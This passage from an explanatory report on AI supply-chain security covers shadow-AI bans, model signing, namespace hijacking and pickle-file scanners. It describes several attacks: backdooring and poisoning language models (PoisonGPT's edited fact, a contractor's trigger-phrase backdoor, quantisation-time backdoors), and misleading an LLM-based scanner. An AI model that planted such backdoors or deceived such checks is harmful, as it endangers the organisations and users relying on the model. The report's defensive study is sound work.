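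The city of Eindhoven dealt with a larger case of this kind in October 2025. Lintermans reports that the city checked 30 days of uploads to public AI tools and found files containing personal data, including youth care records and CVs. It notified the regulator, asked OpenAI to delete the files and tightened its monitoring. It also blocked public AI sites and allowed only Microsoft's Copilot within its own secured system. A 30-day sample can't show what staff uploaded earlier, and Westhoeve (2026) says in *AI in the Workplace* that the extent of the leak is unclear.

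The extension's place at the bottom is provisional. If its manifest lets it read every site and staff use it while working in the claims system, it could be sending out client data all day, which would make it as urgent as the chatbot account. An administrator could block it on internal sites and still let staff use it on ordinary web pages.

### Blocking or supplying an alternative

Organisations that block AI tools argue that approval has to come before use. NL Times' *Amsterdam bans city workers from using Generative AI* (2025) reports that the city told its staff in February 2025 that they may use only AI tools it has found to comply with the law and its own policy. The city feared data leaks, wrong information, hate speech and propaganda. Residents can't switch to another city government if theirs mishandles their records, and nobody can reliably retrieve data once it reaches an outside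 company. A block also takes effect at once, while choosing, checking and buying an alternative may take months.

Some prefer to supply an alternative tool, arguing that a ban doesn't remove the work that led people to AI. "Employees won't just stop using GenAI; they'll start looking for workarounds," the researcher Nick van der Meulen says in PYMNTS's *How to Manage Risks When Employees Use AI Secretly for Work*. He expects them to turn to personal devices and hidden tools, where the risk is harder to manage. The NCSC says organisations can't expect to block every AI tool and should aim to reduce shadow AI instead of eliminating it. Canale and Soulis designed their detector to show users a notice about the company's policy and approved tools instead of blocking anything. They argue that most users act in good faith and may only need to know the rules, and that a company that blocks tools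 can lose what little view it has of AI use.

Much of this dispute depends on how many people stop using a blocked tool and how many continue out of sight. Suppose 100 employees use a public chatbot and the insurer blocks it. If 70 stop and 30 continue on their phones, the block increases total harm only if each hidden user does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a visible one. If 80 continue, the threshold falls to 1.25 times.

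The two policies are compatible, and Eindhoven adopted both. But providing an approved alternative can fail too. In the same month as its ban, Amsterdam stopped a Copilot trial because of privacy risks, according to VNG's *Gemeenten heroverwegen inzet Microsoft Copilot* (2025). Approved tools also have to meet employees' needs. In the survey reported by Journal of Accountancy, 52 per cent of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33 per cent said these fully met their needs.

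### What happened after bans and approved tools

The most careful measurements of a ban come from Italy, whose data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 users of GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy, Austria and France. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, Italians became about half as likely to release software on the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Their total activity on the site didn't measurably change.

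Italians' Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped on the first working day of the ban and faded over the next three. The number of people using Tor bridges, another way around blocks, rose by about 9 per cent. Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that developers lost time finding a way around the ban and then went back to work. This is plausible, but they couldn't observe whether the same developers used these tools. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the ban, found that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7 per cent and that VPN searches returned to their earlier level once the ban ended.

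Findings from Italy's ChatGPT ban are a poor guide to what happens when a company blocks it. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so people may have got around the Italian ban mainly at home. An employee can get around a company's block without a VPN by using a phone on mobile data. But an employer can also discipline staff or give them another tool.

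The evidence on workplace bans is much weaker. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned AI tools. This suggests that bans often fail to stop everyone, but it doesn't show how many people stopped. *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* (Goyal, 2026) makes the stronger claim that bans leave companies less secure, but only as opinion. *The Shadow AI Catch-22* (2026), published by DNV, which sells security services, makes a similar case without measurements.

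A model that seems to support the claim mostly reproduces its own assumptions. Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, conclude that prohibition leaves nearly as much risk as the baseline. They calculate how far existing AI rules remain unenforceable at each level of governance:

remaining gap = baseline gap × (1 − 0.9 × share of seven technical controls in use)

Bello and Hastings define prohibition as a written ban with no technical controls, so the gap stays at the baseline. With three of the seven controls, the gap falls to about 61 per cent of the baseline, and one of those three is a web gateway that can block AI sites. The model is therefore an argument against unenforced bans, and it doesn't test an enforced one. Bello and Hastings describe it as "not empirical".

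The evidence on approved tools comes mainly from companies that sell monitoring. Among Netskope's customers, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell as employer-managed accounts spread, but Netskope did not test whether one caused the other. Harmonic Security's *Enterprise AI Provisioned. So Why Is the Work in Personal Accounts?* (2026) analysed 1.9 million minutes of AI sessions and found that staff still used personal accounts for work when their employers supplied AI. TechRadar's *Every organization is pouring money into AI right now* reports that work made up 64.5 per cent of activity on personal and free accounts, and also mentions clumsy sign-in to the approved tools. SecurityBrief UK reports that a language model sorted conversations from a single seven-week period into work and personal use. The figures include no comparison from before the approved tools arrived, so they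 can't show whether the use of personal accounts had fallen.

A company with several offices could run a better test itself. It could choose half of them at random, give those an approved chatbot two months before the others, and send all of them the same anonymous survey before and after. It could test blocking unapproved AI tools in the same way.

### Measuring progress

The number of unapproved tools detected is the easiest measure to report, but it can fall because staff have stopped using them or because the search no longer sees them. Suppose the insurer blocks the AI sites it knows about and repeats its search three months later:

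| | Before the block | After the block |
|---|---|---|
| Found in traffic | 60 | 30 |
| Found in account records | 40 | 25 |
| Found in both | 24 | 10 |
| Known applications | 76 | 45 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 75 |
| Estimated unseen | 24 | 30 |

The number of known applications has fallen by 41 per cent, but the estimated total by only 25 per cent. The insurer knew of about 76 per cent of its applications before and now knows of about 60 per cent. If some staff have moved to private phones, the true share is lower still, because their tools no longer appear in either source.

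Repeating the anonymous survey and checking how many people use the approved tool would help to show which explanation is right. If 200 people used a chatbot before the insurer blocked it and the approved one gained only 40 users, the other 160 have either given up AI or gone elsewhere. Counting licences isn't enough, since people may have an approved account and still do sensitive work in a personal one. *Employees misusing AI tools*, an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, similarly argues that counts of paid seats and active users don't show what people do with AI. The amount of client data going to unapproved tools is closer to what the insurer wants to reduce, though the insurer can measure only the uploads it sees.

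The speed of decisions is easier to measure. NCSC New Zealand's *Managing unsanctioned IT* recommends a fast route for approving new tools, with clear timelines. The insurer could track how many days a typical request takes and how many discovered tools still lack an owner or a decision. If it finds 12 new tools a month and decides on 8, its backlog grows by 4 a month, however good the decisions are. A rise in the number of tools that staff report voluntarily may be a good sign, even though it makes the inventory longer.

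Every count also depends on how much the insurer searched. If 900 laptops sent in scan results last quarter and only 700 did this quarter, the number of detected tools would probably fall even if nobody changed their behaviour. Canale and Soulis treat a laptop that sends no report for more than a day as a warning. In their tests, a single scan caught an intermittently running agent only about a third of the time, so a company that scans less often will tend to find fewer agents.

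## Checking that a model is the one its maker released

When a search turns up a downloaded model, a security team can check whether its files are the ones the maker released. The team compares the files with a record the maker published, without having to run the model or understand its weights. The check is only as reliable as the team's reason for believing the record came from the maker.

### What a hash can show

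SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic hash function, turns a file of any size into a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

Even the smallest change to a file produces a completely different hash. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in a computer's memory, but their SHA-256 hashes start with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. In a model with seven billion weights in 16-bit half precision, raising one weight from 0.5 to the next value the format can hold, about 0.5005, flips one of the file's 112 billion bits. Users would almost certainly notice no difference in the model's answers, but about half the bits of the hash would change. Comparing hashes therefore shows that two files differ, but not where, how much or whether the difference matters.

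A hash published beside the file helps if the download was damaged, or if an attacker could change the file but not the page. It gives little protection if the attacker controls the page. The fake Privacy Filter repository described in HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) belonged to the attackers, who could have listed a correct hash for every file, including the malicious loader.py. Only a hash from somewhere they couldn't edit would have exposed the fake.

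### How model signing works

Signing ties a model's hashes to its maker's identity, so the user doesn't have to trust the page that lists them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes it. Makers can use the format with Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a public signing service.

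The signing program first computes a hash for each file in the model's folder and lists them all in a manifest. An invented one, with shortened hashes, might read:

```
chat_template.jinja      sha256  5b0e...
config.json              sha256  c41a...
tokenizer.json           sha256  07d9...
weights-1.safetensors    sha256  e8f2...
weights-2.safetensors    sha256  3a6c...
```

One signature then covers the whole list. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if the maker signed each file separately, someone could combine genuine files that don't belong together, such as new weights with an old tokenizer. Signing only the weights is worse, because an attacker can then change the chat template without invalidating the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, which fails if the maker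 signs the entire bundle and the user verifies all of it.

The program signs the manifest with a private key, which the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the manifest, and the check fails if even one character of the manifest has changed. The signature goes in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.

A public key is just a long number, so users also need to know whose it is. Traditionally, a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for who owns a key, issues a certificate naming the owner. The owner must then guard the private key for as long as the certificate is valid, because a thief could use it to sign anything. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub, and receives a certificate that ties a key to that account. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West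 of ML*, the certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker who takes over the account can still sign models in the owner's name.

Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, so users can check the signature after the certificate has expired. A rogue employee could still release a model in the company's name, and the log would show this only to someone who checked it, although Sigstore presents the log as a way to stop such releases. The release notes in Sigstore's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* therefore advise signers to watch the log for unexpected uses of their identity.

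To verify a model, the user gives the program the folder, the signature file and the expected signer's identity. The program checks the certificate, the log entry and the signature, then recomputes the files' hashes and compares them with the manifest. Red Hat demonstrated this with a small IBM model called Granite. Verification succeeded after signing but failed after the demonstrator deleted one configuration file.

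*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends verifying a model straight after the download and again just before a program loads it, because the file could change on a shared disk in between. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool that automates the check on Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers.

The expected identity matters most, because an attacker can sign an altered model with their own account and get a valid signature. Like a hash, the identity has to come from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. But hashes change with every release, while a maker can use one identity for many releases, so a company can look up the identity once and add it to a list of approved signers.

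### Who signs models in 2026

NVIDIA has signed every NVIDIA model it has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to CoSAI. IBM signs its Granite models, but its *Granite trust, safety and security* still calls signing an experimental feature. Users verify versions up to 4.2 against an IBM email address through Sigstore, and versions from 5.0 onwards against a certificate from DigiCert, a commercial certificate authority. A company whose checks use the older method would have to update them to verify the newer models.

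OpenSSF describes a Google prototype that automatically signs models when authors upload them to Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models. This takes almost no effort from the authors, but a signature made at upload can't show whether someone altered the model beforehand.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reports that public model repositories rarely sign whole bundles. A company that accepted only signed models would rule out many useful ones, so most companies will also need a way to handle unsigned models.

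### Lookalike publishers and abandoned names

Without signatures, people tend to identify a model by its name, which is easy to imitate. On Hugging Face, the name consists of a publisher and a model, such as EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the security company Mithril Security demonstrated the problem in *PoisonGPT*. They edited GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, then uploaded it under the publisher name EleuterAI, without the "h".

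Their editing method, ROME, changes one stored fact by adding a small correction to one of the model's tables of weights. The correction is a single column multiplied by a single row, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter. On the ToxiGen benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent. This is weaker evidence of stealth than it sounds, because ToxiGen tests how models handle toxic language, not whether they know history. One question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit, but a tester can't ask about every fact. Comparing the files' hashes with those of EleutherAI's files would have shown that they had been changed, whatever the edit was.

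Huynh and Hardouin acknowledged that the lookalike name depended on a user's mistake. But a correctly spelled name can also lead to the wrong model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that after a publisher deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the name and upload a new model at the old address.

The danger is harder to notice when a publisher has transferred its models than when it has deleted them. Deletion would stop programs that use the models from working, and somebody would probably investigate. But suppose a small company moves its models to the account of a firm that has bought it, then deletes its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so customers' programs keep running and nobody updates them. If an attacker then registers the old name and recreates the models, the redirect stops and the programs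 download the attacker's versions.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offered models from Hugging Face. On each, they found models whose publishers no longer existed, registered one of the names, and uploaded a model containing code that connected to their server. When the services deployed these models, the researchers gained access to the environments running them. On Vertex AI, the environment was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names an attacker could claim. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment.

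Pinning protects against this kind of replacement. A Hugging Face repository keeps a history of its changes, and each saved version, or commit, has an ID computed from its contents. A developer can ask for one exact version:

```
from_pretrained("Author/ModelName", revision="abcdef1234567890")
```

Without the `revision` setting, the library downloads the latest version, whoever uploaded it. If `revision` is set to a full commit ID, an attacker who takes over the name can't substitute different files, because those files would have a different ID and the download would fail. A branch name such as "main" doesn't give this protection, because it always points to the latest version.

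A failed download is safer than a malicious one, but it can still stop a service. Saraf and Balassiano therefore recommend that companies keep their own checked copies of important models and search their code for references to names that others could claim. Pinning doesn't protect developers who choose the wrong repository, so anyone who pins the fake Privacy Filter will still download its malware.

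### Records of how a model was made

A hash or a signature on the files leaves open how the maker produced them. A provenance record fills this gap by describing the base model, the training data and the steps that led to the release. CoSAI recommends that makers sign such records too. An AI bill of materials can hold the same information in a standard form. For a single model, the most useful entries are:

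| Entry | What it might contain | How a user could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, version and hash | Compare the hash with the base model's own release |
| Training data | Source, collection method and hash | Inspect the dataset, if it is available |
| Build steps | Training code, settings and order of stages | Repeat them, usually at great cost |
| Licence | Terms for the model and its data | Read the terms, including the base model's |

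Most users can't check the build steps in practice. Huynh and Hardouin argue that even a fully open recipe wouldn't let users confirm where the weights came from, because randomness in hardware and software makes it practically impossible to train the same weights twice. A signature on the record shows who made the claims but doesn't make them true. If they turn out to be false, users know whom to stop trusting.

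The records are more useful after something goes wrong. If researchers discover that a public dataset contains poisoned examples, a company with good records can list every model it uses that was trained on that dataset, rather than having to ask each maker in turn.

Official guidance now calls for these records. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for AI bills of materials in May 2026, with the support of cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries. Their seven groups cover the record itself, the system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The model group has 13 elements, including the producer, a hash, the licence, the training methods, and a description that covers the model's lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. The dataset group includes where the data came from and the methods used to collect, process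 and label it. These elements supplement the ones for ordinary software, which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and its partners updated in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (CISA, 2026).

The G7 guidance is voluntary, and a record that follows it can still be of little use for detecting tampering. For example, the hash may cover only the weights, or the record's author can mark it as unknown if they have no access to the file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on software bills of materials until July 2025, liked much of the guidance but called many of the groups "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that a bill of materials is not enough without tools that use it, such as vulnerability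 scanners.

Some makers already publish part of this information. IBM has released machine-readable descriptions of its Granite 4.0 models and their datasets. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* calls this a first step towards a full bill of materials. When a maker has published nothing, tools such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit look for a model's likely ancestor by comparing metadata, tokenizers and patterns in the weights. But *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cautions that knowing a model's origin "is not a certificate of benign behavior".

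### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who controlled a particular key or account signed a particular list of hashes. If the files on disk match those hashes, they are the files on the list. The signature doesn't prove that the model is safe or accurate, that its training data were clean, or that the signer knew what the model had learned.

Suppose a company called Larkfield makes a model that sorts insurance claims, and pays a contractor to label 5,000 letters for fine-tuning. The contractor slips in 300 letters containing the phrase "as per my earlier fax" and labels them all for immediate payment. Larkfield trains the model and tests it on letters that don't contain the phrase, so the results look good. It then signs the complete bundle and publishes it.

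The insurer downloads the model, and verification succeeds because the files are exactly what Larkfield released. The contractor can now submit a false claim containing the phrase. If an engineer at the insurer found the backdoor and removed it with further training, the repaired model would fail verification against Larkfield's signature.

CoSAI suggests signing a model at the end of training and again at publication, because an insider could alter it in between. Neither signature would have stopped the contractor, who acted before training began, but a signed record of the training data could have helped Larkfield trace the problem to the contractor's letters.

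### Quantised, merged and fine-tuned copies

Many legitimate changes also alter the hash. Quantisation, for example, shrinks a model by rounding its weights so that each needs fewer bits. If the permitted values are 0.1 apart, weights of 0.48 and 0.52 both become 0.5. Nearly every byte of the weights file changes, so the maker's signature on the original can't confirm that the smaller file is genuine.

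This is a common problem for models on laptops, because people often download quantised versions produced by someone other than the maker. That person can sign the new file, but the signature shows only who produced it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone who adds a backdoor while quantising can sign the result just as validly.

A user could in principle repeat the quantisation from the signed original and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a format popular for local use. Of the 198 that contained a usable file, none recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation. All of them left out the build environment, such as the compiler settings of the quantising software, and the format has no field for it.

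The missing details matter because tiny differences in rounding can change the stored numbers. In a trial with four repositories, the information on the model pages wasn't enough to reproduce any of the main four-bit files. Liu and Tsai then worked out two missing settings, one controlling how the processor rounds when it multiplies and adds, and the other setting the precision of each part of the model. With these, they reproduced seven of eight quantised files exactly on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, and five of eight on Arm processors. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality, but it isn't the default.

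Accepting a near match would be risky. Liu and Tsai built a statistical test to separate harmless rounding differences from tampering. It caught random changes once they affected enough of the weights, but it missed a targeted edit to the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers. Even an exact match shows only that the quantising step was not tampered with. If the original has a backdoor, the smaller copy may have it too, and some attackers design models to misbehave only after quantisation.

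Fine-tuned and merged models need new signatures for the same reason. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, so none of the original models' signatures are valid for the result. If a LoRA adapter stays in its own file, the base model's signature remains valid and only the adapter needs a new one. Once someone adds the adapter into the base weights, the combined file needs its own signature.

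The insurer can verify the maker's original and quantise it itself, rather than rely on a stranger's quantised copy. It can then sign the smaller file with its own key and record the original's hash, the software version and the settings. For a merged model, it should record the hash of every parent, so that if one later proves to have a backdoor, the insurer can find all the models it made from that parent.

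## Scanning model files for code and other unsafe contents

A model file can match its maker's signature and still run code on the computer that loads it. This risk depends largely on the file format, and most model scanners focus on pickle, the riskiest format in common use. They look for code but not for backdoors in the weights, which need different tests.

### How a pickle file runs code

Python programmers use pickle to save almost any object, including trained models. To allow this, a pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which the loader carries out in order. Pickle has 68 instructions, and most only create or arrange plain values. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts six that can lead to running code, because they import or call a Python function or class. Ordinary models need these too. A PyTorch model file, for example, calls a function that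 turns stored bytes into tables of weights, but a malicious file can call a function that deletes files in the same way.

The security company SensePost explains the process with a harmless pickle of six instructions:

| Instruction | What the loader does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL `os.system` | Imports the function that runs operating system commands | `os.system` |
| MARK | Marks where the function's inputs begin | `os.system`, mark |
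| STRING `'echo hello world'` | Adds this text | `os.system`, mark, text |
| TUPLE | Bundles everything above the mark | `os.system`, (text) |
| REDUCE | Calls the function with the bundle as its input | `0` |
| STOP | Returns the top item as the loaded object | empty |

At the fifth instruction, the computer prints "hello world". The function returns 0, indicating that the command succeeded, so a program that should have received a model receives the number 0 instead.

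A scanner can read the same six instructions without running them. Hugging Face's scanner does this with pickletools, a module included with Python that lists a file's instructions, according to the company's *Pickle Scanning*. At GLOBAL, the scanner records the name `os.system` but doesn't import the function. At REDUCE, it records that the loader would call something. It then looks up the name in a list. In a pickle that holds only a sentence of text, the scanner would find no imports or calls, so it would have no name to look up.

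Pickle is less common in new models than in old ones. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in about 45 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3 per cent of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. These figures don't show that pickle use fell by that much, because *DITTO* left out older repositories, many of which people still download. *DITTO* also checked doubtful files individually, while *PickleBall* went by file extensions.

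### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

Kellas and colleagues built a test set of 252 clean models from Hugging Face and 84 malicious ones, some real and some made for testing. Several other teams have since used it, so quite different tools can be compared on nearly the same files.

The simplest scanners flag any file that imports a function on a blocklist. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, and ModelScan, another open-source tool, work mainly this way. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran both on the test set. PickleScan flagged 79 of the 84 malicious files (94 per cent) and ModelScan flagged 75 (89 per cent). Both also flagged the same 16 clean files, a false positive rate of 6.3 per cent.

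Some of the missed files used functions that weren't on the list. Python and its machine learning libraries contain thousands of functions, and some can run a command indirectly. The false alarms came from `getattr`, a function that fetches part of an object by name. YOLO image recognition models use it during loading to fetch one of their own functions, but an attacker could use it to fetch a dangerous one. A scanner that checks only the function's name can't distinguish these uses.

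Scanners look better if testers leave out the files the scanners couldn't read. Qin and colleagues built a larger set of 959 clean and 92 malicious files, and report that ModelScan missed 8.4 per cent of the malicious ones it could read. Their figures imply that it read 83 of the 92 and flagged 76, or 83 per cent of the total. PickleScan caught every malicious file it could read, but failed to read at least seven others. It also wrongly flagged 28.7 per cent of the clean files, far more than in the other test. This may be partly because Qin and colleagues counted warnings about unfamiliar functions as well as forbidden ones.

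Even a modest false positive rate creates a lot of work when malicious models are rare, and analysts who repeatedly dismiss false alarms may well dismiss a real one. Ali and Case ran four scanners, including PickleScan and ModelScan, on 10,000 models from Hugging Face. Together, the scanners flagged 565 models. Manual inspection confirmed that 8 of these were malicious, or about one in 70.

Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, can instead flag every function that isn't on a list of permitted ones, so an attacker gains nothing by finding an obscure function. According to *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, the company built the list from the harmless imports in 3,000 files from popular repositories. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99 per cent of the clean ones. The test was fairly easy, because the company had made the malicious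 files itself by inserting code into clean ones.

Other teams got much worse results, and their findings conflict. Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged 99.5 per cent of the clean files it could read. On the set of 84 malicious and 252 clean files, Ali and Case report that it flagged only 2 of the malicious files and all of the clean ones. Ohayon and colleagues report that, on the same set, it flagged 88 per cent of the malicious files and 43 per cent of the clean ones.

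These results probably reflect Fickling's settings and crashes more than the general value of using a list of permitted functions. Qin and colleagues used Fickling's default list, which permits little more than a few built-in types such as `set` and `bool`, whereas Trail of Bits tested a longer list made for machine learning. Ali and Case mention that Fickling couldn't open PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions. A company that wants to use Fickling should switch on the longer list and test it on models it already runs.

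### Scanners that learn or reason about context

Ohayon and colleagues' scanner, SafePickle, calculates the share of each kind of instruction in a file, ignoring function names. It passes these shares to a classifier trained on files that people have labelled as clean or malicious. The team collected 648 clean and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, trained the classifier on some of them and tested it on the rest. Its best version caught 87.5 per cent of the malicious files and passed 96.9 per cent of the clean ones. But the test was small. The published scores match 14 of 16 malicious files and 126 of 130 clean ones, so one more missed malicious file would have cut the detection rate by about six percentage points.

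The same classifier did much worse on clean files from elsewhere. On the set from Kellas and colleagues, it caught 93 per cent of the malicious files but also wrongly flagged 39.2 per cent of the clean ones. It had apparently learned what clean files looked like in one collection and treated other kinds as suspicious. A company could retrain it on its own models, but would need enough malicious examples. Ohayon and colleagues leave open how well the method would work against an attacker who adjusts a file's mix of instructions.

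Their comparison with other scanners is also doubtful. They report that ModelScan flagged every clean file in this set, but two other teams found that it passed 236 of the 252.

DITTO, the scanner from Qin and colleagues, tries to solve the `getattr` problem by examining how a file uses each function. It works through the pickle's instructions without calling any risky function, and records what the file would pass to each one and what would happen to the result. A language model then checks whether the recorded behaviour looks like normal loading. On the team's own set of files, DITTO caught all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged an average of 7 of the 959 clean ones, taking about four seconds per file.

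DITTO's result depended heavily on the language model. When Qin and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1-nano, a small and older model, DITTO missed 24 malicious files, though these were demonstrations that did no real harm. An attacker can also put text in the file to mislead the language model. DITTO still caught the attack when the team tried this in a preliminary test, but that is little evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker.

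### Restricted loading

A restricted loader opens the file but blocks any function that isn't on its list of allowed functions. PyTorch's weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, has a short list that covers what most PyTorch models need. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, it blocked all 84 malicious models, but also 95 of the 252 clean ones (37.7 per cent).

The share of legitimate models that fail to load in weights-only mode depends on which libraries made them. All 76 models from sentence_transformers, a text library, loaded, but none of the 51 from YOLOv11 did. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4 per cent contained at least one model that this mode would refuse. A company with a mixture of models would probably see a rate closer to this one.

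PickleBall, a loader that Kellas and colleagues built, analyses each library's source code to list the classes and functions that the library's models need. This took about 14 seconds for a typical library. If a model names anything not on the list, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and stops the model only if it tries to use the placeholder. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but it also failed to load 51 of the 252 clean ones (20.2 per cent). Ohayon and colleagues point out that if an attacker had altered a library's code, PickleBall could permit the attacker's functions.

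When a restricted loader blocks a useful model, people are tempted to switch the restriction off. Sometimes a library has already done so. The text library flair turns off weights-only mode in its own loading function because its models won't load otherwise. A developer who follows flair's instructions may not realise that the protection is off.

### Observing a model in a sandbox

A company can load a model file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, and record what the file does instead of predicting it. ModelShield, from Ali and Case, loads each model, runs it on made-up input and records its system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to another computer. It then compares these calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. It raises an alarm if a model reads a file of passwords and then sends a similar amount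 of data to an outside address, but not if the model only reads the file.

ModelShield flagged 47 of the 84 malicious files (56 per cent) and none of the 252 clean ones. Of the 37 malicious files it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, including 16 that only printed a message. Another nine needed Windows or software that the sandbox didn't have, four were broken and one was mislabelled. The 56 per cent therefore understates how well the method works on real malware.

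ModelShield caught only five of the eight malicious models that the inspectors confirmed among the 10,000 from Hugging Face. It also can't catch code that waits for a certain date or input, because such code does nothing during the test, which typically lasts 12 seconds. JFrog, another security company, notes that some code runs only when the model makes a prediction. A sandbox test should therefore run the model as well as load it.

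In a larger scan, ModelShield found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face between late March and early May 2026. ModelScan flagged 12 of these, PickleScan 23, Fickling 33 and a fourth scanner, ModelAudit, 38. These counts show how much the lists miss in practice, but not that ModelShield is better overall, because the 41 include only models it detected.

These are the results of the main tools on the set that Kellas and colleagues built:

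| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught | Clean files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Forbidden functions | 94% | 6% |
| ModelScan | Forbidden functions | 89% | 6% |
| Fickling, first test | Permitted functions | 2% | 100% |
| Fickling, second test | Permitted functions | 88% | 43% |
| SafePickle, trained on other files | Learned classifier | 93% | 39% |
| Weights-only mode | Restricted loading | 100% | 38% |
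| PickleBall | Restricted loading | 100% | 20% |
| ModelShield | Sandbox | 56% | 0% |

For the two restricted loaders, the last column is the share of legitimate models that stop working. A scanner only flags files, so its figure has that meaning only if the company rejects every flagged file.

### What a safetensors file contains

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, makes most of this scanning unnecessary because it has no instructions. A file has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is a piece of text that lists each tensor (a table of numbers) with its number type, its shape, and where its data start and end. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. A file with one small table might look like this:

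```
[8 bytes]    length of the header
[header]     {"layer1.weight": {"dtype": "F16",
                                "shape": [2, 3],
                                "data_offsets": [0, 12]}}
[12 bytes]   six numbers of two bytes each
```

To load this file, a program reads the length, then the header, and copies bytes 0 to 12 into a table with two rows and three columns. The header can also hold notes, such as the name of the software that made the file, but only as text. The format has no way to import or call a function, so nobody could write the "hello world" example in it. The loader can also check that the file is consistent. Six two-byte numbers take up 12 bytes, so the file would be faulty if the header gave any other length. Kellas and colleagues note that independent auditors have examined the format's security.

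Safetensors is safer, but it can't store a model's architecture, which is the plan for how its layers fit together (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024, *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*). That plan has to come from a library or from scripts that accompany the model.

A repository that offers safetensors may also contain pickle files, because developers often keep the old pickle version after converting a model. Kellas and colleagues also found fine-tuned versions of recent language models, such as Qwen-3, that came with an extra pickle file of training settings. A company that needs a model available only as a pickle can convert it to safetensors, but conversion normally involves loading the pickle once, so the company should do it in an isolated environment.

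### What changing the format leaves

**Accompanying scripts.** The fake Privacy Filter's loader.py would have worked just as well next to a safetensors file. Some legitimate models also come with their own Python code, which Hugging Face's transformers library runs only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. A reviewer should read these scripts and pin their version, as with any other outside software.

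**Keras layers.** Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a Lambda layer that can contain almost any Python function. Developers use it for small calculations that no standard layer performs, but an attacker can put harmful code in it. According to Casey and colleagues, Keras versions above 2.13 require the program that loads the model to define the function, which helps unless the attacker also supplies that program. Scanners can easily detect a Lambda layer, but they can't easily determine whether it is dangerous. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that two scanners on Hugging Face flagged models with harmless Lambda layers. Developers should replace Lambda layers with standard ones where possible.

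**Computation graphs.** ONNX and TensorFlow's SavedModel, two other common formats, store the list of operations that turn an input into an answer. Some TensorFlow operations can read or write files, and clean models use them too. In tests by Ali and Case, ModelScan and ModelAudit gave clean graphs the same warnings as malicious graphs that used the same operations.

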